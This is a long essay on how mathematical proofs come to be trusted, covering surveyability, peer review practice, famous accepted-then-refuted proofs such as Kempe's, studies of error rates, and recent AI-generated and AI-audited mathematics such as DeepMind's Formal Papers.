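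On this view, Appel and Haken had *a priori* knowledge of their theorem, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on experience. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree, because the program only automated forms of reasoning that people already used. They don't extend the point to language models, because the models are opaque and we can't say that they automate human reasoning. They argue that adding a proof checker that automates human forms of proof-checking would solve this problem, even if nobody could survey the proofs. If a person approved the steps in place of the checker, anyone with good reason to think that this person often misses flaws would lose their entitlement to rely on the approval, as they would with a checker that had a known bug.

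It isn't clear that someone who only wants to know whether to believe a theorem should care whether it is known a priori or a posteriori, since neither label determines how likely the proof is to contain a mistake. Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that we know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, yet holds that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Swart (1980) holds that all mathematical truths may reasonably count as a priori however people reach them, but also proposes a new category between conjectures and theorems.

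### Following the steps and seeing that they suffice

In 2006, O. Bradley Bassler suggested a distinction that is more useful here, between following each step (local surveyability) and grasping how the steps together prove the theorem (global surveyability). Secco and Pereira apply it to the four-colour proof, which people can survey globally, although they cannot survey its computer part locally. A reader of the outline above can see, without checking any configurations, why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem.

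Conversely, a reader may follow many of a proof's arguments without understanding its overall strategy. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a central problem about whole numbers, using methods that few other mathematicians understood. Four years later, as John D. Cook recounts, *Nature* quoted the mathematician Vesselin Dimitrov, who could follow many of the arguments to some extent but found the overall strategy "totally elusive".

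Approving each step seems to secure only local surveyability. Suppose the proof of Lemma 3 cites Lemma 40, and the proof of Lemma 40 cites Lemma 3. A reader who takes each cited lemma as given can approve every step, although the argument is circular and proves neither lemma. Or suppose the discharging part of the four-colour proof shows that every map contains one of 1,482 configurations, but a copying error leaves one of them off the list for the reducibility test. The other 1,481 are all correctly judged reducible, but the theorem doesn't follow.

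Someone could find both of these flaws without understanding maps, by checking that each proof cites only earlier results and by comparing two lists. If the author writes "the configurations tested are the same as those in the unavoidable set" as a separate step, a reader who approves steps will have to check that too. Approving each step therefore guarantees more when more of the argument's structure is written down. A formal derivation includes all of its structure, so correct steps in the right order are enough to make it valid. An informal proof usually leaves some of the structure to the reader, and nothing prompts a reader who judges only the written steps to supply it.

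This suggests that a person can know a theorem is true without a global view of its proof, provided that someone or something has checked how the parts fit together. A global view can still help with checking as well as understanding. Someone who knows the plan of the four-colour proof knows that the two lists have to match, and so will think to compare them. Descartes wanted his single view for a similar reason, to be more certain.

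Understanding *why* a theorem is true goes beyond knowing that it is true. The geometer Thurston (1994) thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof reflected a desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. Appel's story about the divided audience suggests there were real doubts as well, at least at first. Those doubts should be weaker now that Gonthier has produced a formal proof of the whole theorem, but the formal proof does not make the 1,482 cases more illuminating.

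The philosopher Yehuda Rav proposed a thought experiment, retold by Enayat, that separates certifying a conclusion from developing mathematical ideas. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that correctly answers whether any mathematical statement is true. (Logicians have shown that no such machine is possible.) Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs and would lose the occasion to do so. His objection doesn't apply to certification, since the machine's owner would know which statements were true, on better grounds than any referee has.

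### Belief as the product of a community

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that even the certainty of mathematics comes from what people do with proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarizes their case. A theorem becomes reliable as many people read, doubt, simplify, teach, generalize and use it. Formal verifications of computer programs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody does these things with them, and they can't become reliable in the same way.

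By this account, approving each step of a proof is a small part of what makes the proof trustworthy. The approver reads the argument once, in the author's order and terms. A colleague who tries to generalize the theorem, or a lecturer who has to explain it to students, approaches it from another direction and may notice a flaw that the approver missed. This account is plausible for the most-used theorems but less so for minor results, which few people may ever try to use. Even wide use doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw soon. Noel Baker's faulty proof stood for about half a century while other papers relied on the theorem.

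The social process also involves much trust. Thirty years after the original paper, Lipton (2009) wrote in *the four color theorem* that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though "not on any first hand knowledge". He knew Appel's son, who had described helping with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty about the credit. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why we shouldn't trust some software too.

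*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the 1979 argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, 162 of which had Lean verification. It raises three objections to treating such output as mathematical knowledge.

The first problem is statement fidelity, since a system may give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. A similar problem arose with Euler's formula for solid bodies with flat faces, by which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. Euler did not define these bodies tightly enough to exclude one shaped like a picture frame, for which the result is 0, or a cube with a hollow inside, for which it is 4. Mathematicians took another century to settle on a definition that excluded both. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on approved steps, because every step can be right for the bodies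 the author had in mind even when the statement also covers others.

Their second objection is a regress. To trust a checked proof, we have to trust the checker, the compiler that built it, and the operating system underneath. They infer that if mathematicians can't verify every link, including the tools, the "proof" is only a dogmatic assertion. That standard would also rule out most of what mathematicians believe, including Lipton's belief in the four-colour theorem, and the same regress applies to referees, since someone would have to check them too. Their worry that so many results would depend on the same software is more convincing, because a flaw in a shared checker or library could affect all of them together.

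Finally, DeMillo and Lipton say that even a perfect proof, if unreadable, conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified, and "fails to function as a proof at all". But that bit is what matters to someone who needs to rely on the theorem. They come close to granting this in their conclusion, where they list machine-generated proofs, Lean verifications, public examination and later applications as different grounds for rational inference. As a test, they propose that a company that thinks its system has solved an important problem should pick one result, send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and answer questions from the floor. Such a session would test the definitions and the overall plan better than approving each step would, but an hour of questions could cover only a fraction of a long proof.

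Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher and a mathematician, go further and deny that correctness gives proofs their value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and by its *epistemic value* they mean how well it serves the purposes of proofs in mathematics. They argue that correctness isn't sufficient for epistemic value, because a correct proof can establish something no mathematician has any reason to care about, or establish its result in a way nobody can learn from.

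They also argue that it isn't necessary, citing fruitful mistakes. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) founded algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, but it had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. One false claim, that a certain algebraic test is enough to identify a three-dimensional sphere, led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of that conjecture earned three Fields Medals, and a fourth that the winner declined.

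This seems right about the value of a proof, but it makes little difference to certification. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect proof can't justify anything by itself, and that satisfactory justification ultimately requires mathematically correct arguments. Anyone who had approved every step of *Analysis Situs* would have been wrong, however much good came of the paper.

They make one claim that would matter more if it were true. They say that justification lies in the whole activity of making and testing proofs, and that without this activity the marks on the page are no evidence of whether a proof can be formalized. This can't be right for the five lines about primes, which a reader can check completely without knowing where they came from. It is more plausible for a 200-page manuscript, where an expert's confidence depends partly on knowing that the author tried the obvious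 counterexamples and that the method has worked on related problems. A reader of a machine-written proof may not know either of these things.

### When different people approve different parts

No single person will approve every step of a long enough argument. John Hardwig asked in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) who knows the result in such a case. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence for its conclusion. The physicist Alan Thorndike had already written in 1967 that the experimenter was "not one person, but a composite", a remark quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*.

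A simplified version of Hardwig's puzzle has three people. Ann has proved m and Ben has proved n. Carla has checked neither proof, but she knows that both exist and can show that m and n together imply p. If nobody has checked all three parts, does anybody know p? Hardwig saw two ways to say yes. Either Carla knows p "vicariously", on evidence that only other people possess, or the three know p as a group, though none of them knows it individually. Otherwise we would have to say that nobody knows p, and that nobody knows a large part of modern science either.

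Burge's account favours the answer that Carla knows p, provided she has no reason to doubt Ann or Ben. Either answer allows a proof to be known when a different person has approved each part. But in addition to having the approvals, Carla has to know that the m Ann proved is the same m she uses.

Suppose a team divides up the four-colour proof. One reader approves the unavoidable set, taking "map" to mean a map in which exactly three countries meet at each point. Another approves the final theorem, taking "map" to mean any map. Both are careful, and each is right about the part they read. If Cayley's argument connecting the two kinds of map is missing from the text, nobody has been asked to approve it, and a coordinator who only counts approvals won't notice the omission.

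## Accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which the argument fails. The proof relies on recolouring two parts of a map, which is safe for either part alone but may not be when both are recoloured.

Kempe's plan was to remove a country, colour the rest of the map, and put the country back. He first showed that every map has at least one country, X, with at most five neighbours. Kempe told his readers to cover X with a patch of paper and extend the surrounding borders until they met at a point on the patch, as Sipka recounts in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. The new map has one country fewer. If four colours are enough for every map of that size, we can colour it, put X back, and give X any colour that none of its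 neighbours has. Maps with up to four countries are easy, so repeating the argument would deal with maps of every size.

The plan works immediately unless X's neighbours use all four colours. In that case Kempe recoloured part of the map to free a colour for X.

### Chains and swaps

The *red-green chain* of a red country is the set of countries reachable from it by passing only through red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighbours the same colour. Within the chain, one of any two neighbours is still red and the other green. Any country bordering the chain is blue or yellow, because a red or green one would belong to the chain.

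Suppose X has four neighbours, which in order around X are A (red), B (blue), C (yellow) and D (green). If A's red-yellow chain doesn't include C, we swap the colours in that chain. A turns yellow, C stays yellow, and X can be red. If the chain does include C, the chain and X form a ring that separates B from D. B's blue-green chain can't cross the ring, so it doesn't include D, and we swap the colours in that chain instead. B turns green, and X can be blue.

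When X has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them. Let the neighbours be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue), in that order around X. If A's red-yellow chain does not include C, or its red-green chain does not include D, swapping the two colours in that chain removes red from X's neighbours. The hard case is when the red-yellow chain includes C and the red-green chain includes D. Kempe's argument for this case has three steps.

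1. The red-yellow chain from A to C cuts B off from D. Swapping B's blue-green chain therefore turns B green and leaves X's other neighbours as they were.
2. The red-green chain from A to D cuts E off from C. Swapping E's blue-yellow chain therefore turns E yellow and leaves X's other neighbours as they were.
3. After both swaps, none of X's neighbours is blue, so X can be blue.

Steps 1 and 2 are each true of a swap made on the original colouring. Step 3 seems to combine them, but the first swap changes the colouring before the second is made.

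### A map that defeats the method

A map of nine countries is enough to show the problem. Country X is in the middle, and A, B, C, D and E form a ring around it. Three more countries, P, Q and R, lie outside the ring and all border one another. P also borders A, B and C, Q borders D, E and A, and R borders C and D.

| Country | Original colour | After B's swap only | After E's swap only | After B's swap, then E's |
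|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | red | red | red |
| B | blue | green | blue | green |
| C | yellow | yellow | yellow | **blue** |
| D | green | green | green | green |
| E | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| P | green | blue | green | yellow |
| Q | yellow | yellow | blue | blue |
| R | red | red | red | red |

This is the hard case. A's red-yellow chain runs through Q and R to C, and its red-green chain runs through P and R to D. B's blue-green chain consists of B and P, and E's blue-yellow chain consists of E and Q. Either swap alone does what Kempe expected.

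However, P and Q are neighbours, and making both swaps at once would turn both of them blue. Making the swaps one after the other also fails. Heawood, quoted by Sipka, wrote that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail." If B's swap comes first, it turns P blue, which breaks the red-green chain that separated E from C. E's blue-yellow chain then runs through Q and P to C, so swapping it turns E yellow but also turns C blue, and X still has neighbours of all four colours. If E's swap comes first, B's swap then turns D blue.

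The theorem still holds for this map. We can colour X and Q blue, A and C red, B, E and R yellow, and D and P green.

Kempe's method usually works. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, note that it always succeeds on maps with eight countries or fewer. Five groups of them independently programmed the method and ran it on two nine-country maps, taking the countries in every possible order. Four groups found that it failed for about 14% of the orders on one map and under 2% on the other. The fifth got 3.6% and 0.5%, because of some difference in its program or in how it calculated the rates. Somebody testing the proof on a few small maps could easily have seen nothing wrong.

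An ideal reader checking each step would reject step 3, because it doesn't follow. But a reader who has just approved steps 1 and 2 may miss the error, because step 3 seems only to combine two harmless changes. The error is much easier to see if the author names the original colouring f and the colouring after the first swap g. Step 2 shows that E's chain misses C in f, but step 3 needs it to miss C in g, which nobody has proved. A formal derivation has to distinguish f from g, whereas Kempe put both swaps into one sentence, ending with "A, C, and D remaining unchanged".

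The mathematician J. J. Sylvester had commissioned Kempe's paper for the new *American Journal of Mathematics*, according to Wilson, and *Nature* had announced the result. Sipka suggests two reasons why nobody noticed the flaw. The paper's sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, so none of them shows the argument applied to a complicated map. The paper is also almost entirely prose, which makes the argument hard to check. After Heawood found the flaw, Kempe tried to repair the proof but couldn't. A different proof, published by Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880, also lasted eleven years before Julius Petersen pointed out a gap, as Thomas notes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

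Heawood saved part of Kempe's argument and used it to prove that five colours are always enough. With five colours, the hard case is five neighbours of five different colours. A single swap always frees a colour, for the same reason as in the case of four neighbours, so the proof doesn't need a second swap that the first could spoil.

### A false rule and a missing case

Most failed proofs go wrong in simpler ways. In 2002 Daniel Biss published a paper about loops in a space, which mathematicians combine by following one loop and then another. Biss needed this operation to be continuous, meaning that a small change to either loop makes only a small change to the combined loop. The proof assumed that pairing two quotient maps, a particular kind of map, always gives another quotient map. This is true for many familiar spaces but not in general, and Paul Fabel later found a space in which combining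 loops isn't continuous. The paper was retracted in 2017, fifteen years after publication, according to Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a dated list of such cases.

Approving each step should catch this sort of error. A reader who asked which rule justified the inference would have found that the rule had exceptions. The referees and early readers evidently didn't ask, or were satisfied with the answer.

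Bernstein also lists a theorem by Biss and Benson Farb, published in 2005 in *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. The theorem was that a certain group of symmetries of a surface can't be built up from finitely many of its members. Biss and Farb retracted it in 2009 and wrote that the question "should be considered an open problem". Other mathematicians have since proved the opposite for all but the simplest surfaces.

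In 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional algebraic structures with a mistake that was harder to find. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* gives the history. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the theorem couldn't be true, but he hadn't found which step of the original proof was wrong. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, went through the details for years and stayed convinced that the theorem was right. He confirmed the error in the autumn of 2013. The proof was correct in all the difficult cases, but the theorem was false in the simple case, which they "never bothered to check."

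For fifteen years, mathematicians had two arguments with incompatible conclusions, and nobody had identified a bad step in either. If reviewers had approved every step of both, they would have learned only that at least one approval was mistaken. Looking for the bad step among the difficult cases would not have found it, because those cases were correct. It would have been more useful to check whether the cases in the proof covered everything in the theorem, which a reader can do without being able to follow the hardest parts.

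Voevodsky thought the authors' reputation had protected the paper from scrutiny. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

### Results that others relied on too soon

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one large case, the *quasithin* groups, depended on an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason, which Gorenstein wrongly believed was finished. Specialists who went back to the manuscript found that it left parts of the case unproved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a new proof of about 1,200 pages, published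 in 2004.

This could happen without anyone approving a false step. Every finished article could be correct, and the summary could correctly explain how the articles would fit together, while one article was still unfinished. In the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Carla, this is like Carla relying on Ben's proof of n when Ben has only a long draft. A coordinator who asked for the complete text of each part, and the name of someone who had read it to the end, would have found the problem without doing any group theory.

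The literature behind the classification may have other problems. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about it, and Bernstein's list includes them. A false claim in one article doesn't make the classification false, since the proof may not need the claim or may need only a weaker version. But somebody has to check each place where another author used the false claim.

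Borrowed results can fail even when the proof that borrows them is short. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, describes an equation that Vassilev-Missana published in a refereed journal in 2016:

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

Here P(s) is the sum of 1/pˢ over all primes p, and ζ(s), the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. In 2021 Léo Agélas extended the equation and used it in a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. While trying to understand that proof, Brent found that the equation was false. When s is 2, the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side is about 1.2230.

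We can also see that the equation is false without a calculator. The left side, written as a sum over whole numbers, has a term for 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. The right side multiplies together terms from at most two primes, so it can't produce a number with three different prime factors. Brent recommends testing equations numerically whenever it is convenient, since this reveals a surprising number of errors. The test takes a small program and doesn't require knowing where the equation came from.

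### A claim that went beyond its proof

In 1933 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that there is a mechanical method for deciding whether a formula of a certain form can be made true. His proof covered only formulas without an equals sign, but he ended the paper by remarking that the same method would also work for formulas with one. Logicians later tried and failed to prove this, and in 1984 Warren Goldfarb proved that no mechanical method exists for formulas of this form when they can contain an equals sign.

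Gödel's proof was right, so a reader could have correctly approved every step of it. But a reader who also tried to check his remark that the same method works would have found no written details. A phrase like "the same method works" is therefore a good place to check more carefully.

The failures can be sorted by what a reader would have had to do to catch them.

| What failed | Case | What exposed it | What a reader approving steps would need to do |
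|---|---|---|---|
| A false step | Biss's 2002 paper | A counterexample | Ask for the rule behind the inference and test it |
| Steps that clash | Kempe | A counterexample | Check that earlier claims still hold after each change |
| A missing step | Kapranov and Voevodsky | A counterexample | Compare the cases in the proof with those in the theorem |
| A missing step | Quasithin groups | A return to the unfinished manuscript | Confirm that a complete proof of every part exists |
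| A false borrowed result | Agélas's use of the published equation | An attempt to understand a later proof | Test the borrowed result or read its proof |
| A misstated claim | Gödel's closing remark | A proof of the opposite | Compare the claim with what the steps establish |

Step-by-step approval clearly includes only the first of these checks. Kempe's error is a borderline case, since a reader could catch it at step 3 but would have to notice that an earlier fact no longer held. The other four require the reader to look for something that isn't in the steps, or to open another document. An author could turn most of these checks into steps by writing them out, for example "these are all the cases", as with the two lists in the four-colour proof.

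Counterexamples exposed half of these failures, and they are much quicker to check than proofs. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, points out that if someone shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Someone with a few hours to check a long argument might therefore do better to test its main claims on small cases than to start approving steps from line 1. But a counterexample can only expose a false claim, so if the claim is true and only its proof is wrong, someone has to examine the proof to find the error.

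### True theorems with bad proofs

Many claims have held up even though a proof of them was wrong. The four colour theorem is true, although neither Kempe nor Tait had proved it. In 1993, Nick Katz found a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it the next year. A proof in a paper by Castillo-Ramirez and coauthors described some of its objects incorrectly, but the theorem still seems to hold with the right description.

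Noel Baker's 1970 theorem, however, could not be repaired. In a 2018 paper that Bernstein quotes, Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith credit Julien Duval with noticing the flaw and prove that Baker's claim is false. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* eight years earlier, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

In cryptography, a false theorem can leave people open to attack. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an encryption scheme that became an international standard. Experts had approved the proof, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in it and presented practical attacks on the scheme.

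We can't use cases like these to estimate how often accepted proofs are wrong. People retell errors that were surprising, involved famous mathematicians or went unnoticed for a long time, and important papers get more readers who might find a mistake. An error in a paper that nobody has used may never be found. Bernstein adds that the best-known lists consist mainly of old examples, which can give the impression that the problem has gone away. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check papers without knowing in advance which ones are wrong.

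### How common errors are

The closest thing to such a sample for human readers comes from George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and read them carefully. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through the reviews and counted the papers in which Bergman had found an error. Lamport counted a false statement in a proof or theorem as an error only if the author had believed it, which excluded typos.

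Of the first 51 reviews, 17 reported errors. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, later counted all 84 of Bergman's reviews and found that 28 reported errors, again a third. In 11 of the 84, or 13%, a stated result was wrong. Lamport published the new count partly to correct what he had told audiences over the previous ten years, that about a third of refereed papers contain incorrect *theorems*, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

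These figures may not apply to all of mathematics, because they come from one reviewer and mostly from one field, ring theory. Even a random sample of 84 papers would only place the true rate between about 24% and 44%. The count also depended on Lamport's judgment, from each review, of whether the author had believed the incorrect statement. When recounting the first 51, Lamport couldn't decide about one review and classified it as reporting no error, which kept the total at 17. Two of the papers without errors only corrected mistakes from papers Bergman had already reviewed, so Lamport thought they shouldn't have been counted. Bergman presumably missed some errors, which would make the true rate in these papers higher.

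Of the first 51 papers, eight had incorrect results, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Borrowing false results is evidently common enough to matter, at least in a small field where people use each other's theorems.

The figure of one in three implies a rough error rate per step. If a typical paper has 300 steps and errors are independent, a third of papers will contain an error when about one step in 740 is still wrong after the author and referees have checked it. Even careful checking could therefore leave errors in a third of papers. The number 300 is a guess, and doubling it would halve the rate per step.

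In the example with 1,000 steps and one reader, we supposed that only one flaw in twenty was fatal. But in Bergman's sample, 11 of the 28 papers with errors, or about two in five, had an incorrect result. That makes one in twenty look optimistic. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers don't mention every small flaw, and an incorrect result may need only an extra assumption to make it true.

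### The Formal Papers audit

AI systems can now check far more papers than Bergman could. Castillo-Ramirez asked AI to look at a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the reports gave real counterexamples to stated theorems. The accuracy of these reports is encouraging, but Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

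In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a much larger collection, *Formal Papers*, made up of research papers in mathematics and computer science that AI has translated into Lean, including their definitions, theorems and proofs. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports 27,939 papers, while Root.cz's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* reports 25,031. About 90% of the papers date from 2021 to 2026.

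When the AI couldn't prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and checked it in Lean. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that 1,109 papers have a record headed "Refuted Key Results". That is about 4% of the collection. According to Root.cz, about another 75% have remarks about smaller matters, such as differences in wording.

These percentages are not error rates. Lean can confirm that a counterexample refutes the formal statement, but the AI may have misread the paper, overlooked a condition or used an old version. Google DeepMind warns on its site that people still need to verify the remarks and check whether each formal statement matches the original. It also asks them to verify the wording of what it calls *megatheorems*, known results that the collection takes as axioms because nobody has yet proved them in its library. As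 of early December, the records listed the original authors as not yet contacted.

Some of the reported errors are easy to repair. In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed, without stating it, that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, reaches a lowest value. The AI gave an example in which the loss approaches 0 without reaching it, then added the missing assumption and proved the corrected theorems. The original theorems were misstated, and the corrected versions are probably what the paper's authors meant.

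A paper published in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025 seems to have more serious problems. According to Root.cz, the paper argues that certain averages approach 1, but the AI gave an example in which their real part stays at one half. The published version also contains the disputed claim. The AI repaired this part by a different method, but it reported other problems without offering repairs.

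In another recent audit, the author used Claude to look for mistakes in astrophysics papers and announced 872 major errors before checking them. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, explains that these came from detailed checks of only 659 papers, and that many of the reported errors were the AI's own mistakes. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few. The first was an objection to a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and did not consider it an error. A counterexample checked in Lean is much better evidence than an objection like this, although the formal statement may still not be the right one.

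Even if all 1,109 refutations were correct, the resulting 4% would not conflict with Bergman's one in three, because Bergman counted bad proofs of true theorems, which a record of refuted results leaves out. The 4% is better compared with the 13% of papers in which a result was wrong. The collection also can't show that the remaining papers are sound. If the AI proves a paper's theorem in a different way, Lean will accept the theorem, but the published proof that human referees approved may still be flawed.

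## How referees and expert panels check proofs

When a mathematics journal accepts a paper, usually only one referee has checked the proofs. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers about what referees do. Some also shared a total of 100 technical reports on whether a paper was correct, 120 short opinions on whether a result was important, and 50 emails. Most of the journals they discussed were highly ranked, and the interviewees chose which documents to share, so the study may overrepresent careful refereeing.

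Checking a paper typically takes eight to ten hours. Some papers take 50 hours, and one interviewee remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. Leading journals often ask a senior mathematician whether a paper matters and a younger one whether it is correct. One editor explained that older referees who can see how to prove a lemma don't read the proof in the paper.

When Greiffenhagen asked referees how they check a paper, many began by saying they don't read it line by line. One thought that doing so would make it harder to see the overall argument. This referee first looks for the proof's main structure, then separates the steps that known techniques could plausibly handle from those that seem mysterious, spending most of the time on the mysterious steps and leaving some of the plausible ones unchecked. Another, who knows where the difficulty in a famous problem lies, will open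 a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be".

Referees also slow down when something looks odd, such as a result that seems too strong for its methods, a small lemma that doesn't fit with other papers in the area, or a sudden drop in detail. They give other parts very little attention. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

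Greiffenhagen summarizes two other studies with similar findings. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked only the surprising ones in detail. They also considered the author's reputation. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found more variety in whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors.

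Editors disagree about how many of a paper's proofs referees should check. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent questions to 27 editors, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered the question about proofs, six thought a referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61% at top journals and about 43% at middle-ranking ones.

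These are the impressions of a few editors, but if they are even roughly right, acceptance by a journal is weak evidence that anyone checked the whole proof. In the earlier example of a clean first pass, a 10% chance that the reader had stopped paying attention made the pass nearly worthless. A mediocre referee is better than one who approves everything, but readers of the published paper can't tell which kind it had.

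Geist and colleagues retell an extreme case from 1953, when the journal *Econometrica* was considering the Arrow–Debreu theorem, now a foundation of mathematical economics. An associate editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on a report of a few lines with four typographical corrections and on comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem, but they could have learned little about its proof from knowing that it had passed review.

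Referees in mathematical fields agree with one another more than referees in other fields do. Geist and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two referees agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. But these referees were recommending whether to accept papers, so they may have agreed because they found the same topics interesting, trusted the same authors, or skipped the same routine lemmas.

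### What referees find

Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees rarely find mistakes that destroy a result. More often they find *gaps*, where they can't see how the author got from one line to the next. Usually the author can supply the missing detail, but sometimes filling the gap forces changes elsewhere, or the author can't fill it and withdraws the paper. The referee may also have failed to follow a sound step. One referee wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!"

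Sometimes disagreement over a proof is never resolved. One editor couldn't get anybody to comment on a paper, and learned only from a conversation at a party that the specialists doubted the result, though none of them had found a mistake. It isn't clear how to treat such a paper under a rule that accepts an argument once every step has passed.

Errors that referees miss mostly surface when someone, often the author, tries to use the result. An interviewee described a doctoral student who was explaining a result at the blackboard when the supervisor realized it couldn't be true. The student had checked every calculation and all were right, but the argument relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

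### The case for choosing where to look

Skipping half a paper may be a reasonable use of a referee's limited time. Suppose a referee has ten hours to check a proof with 200 steps, of which 20 are hard and 180 are routine. Reading evenly allows three minutes for each step. Reading selectively could allow 25 minutes for each hard step and about half a minute for each routine one. Suppose also that the referee catches 10% of flaws in half a minute, 40% in three minutes and 80% in 25 minutes. These numbers are all invented to show what the choice depends on.

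| Average number of flaws | Left after even reading | Left after selective reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in hard steps, 0.2 in routine steps | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.12 in hard steps, 1.08 in routine steps | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In the first row, most flaws are in the hard steps, and selective reading misses about half as many as even reading. In the second row, every step is equally likely to be wrong, and selective reading misses more. With these catch rates, selective reading is better when more than about 43% of the flaws are in the hard steps, which make up a tenth of the proof.

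When the author is human, a referee who checks only the hard steps might still catch the fatal errors, even if many small ones remain in the text. A specialist has done the routine steps many times before, while the hard ones are new, so mistakes seem more likely in the hard steps. An error in a hard step is also more likely to be fatal, since an author can often repair a routine step by a standard method.

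However, some of Greiffenhagen's own evidence suggests that flaws can also be in easy steps. One interviewee remarked that mistakes must be hidden somewhere, "because at least the author cannot see them", and an author can easily miss a mistake in a step that seems obvious. Kapranov and Voevodsky's error was in the simple case. We can't learn from interviews what share of flaws is in hard steps. We would need a collection of proofs with known errors.

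The author's record also affects how closely referees read. One editor told Geist and colleagues that "almost nothing needs be checked" when the author is well known, since submitting a correct paper is the author's concern, but insisted on a full check of good results from lesser-known authors. This can make sense, because the same approval is stronger evidence that a proof is correct when the author makes fewer mistakes. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought the system would break down if referees were equally strict with everyone. But errors by respected people last longer as a result, which Voevodsky complained had happened with his own paper.

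### When the author is a model

Part of this method still works when a model wrote the proof. A referee who knows where any proof of the result must do something new can look for that step in the machine's proof, unless the model has found a different route. The referee can also check the result against known examples, since a result that contradicts one is false. Both tests depend on the referee's knowledge of the subject rather than of the author.

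The author's record is harder to replace. Greiffenhagen's editors trust people within the areas they know well and check their work more closely outside them. That trust comes from papers that have stood up to years of use. Developers replace models within months, so mathematicians have little time to use a model's theorems before its successor arrives, and the successor may make different mistakes.

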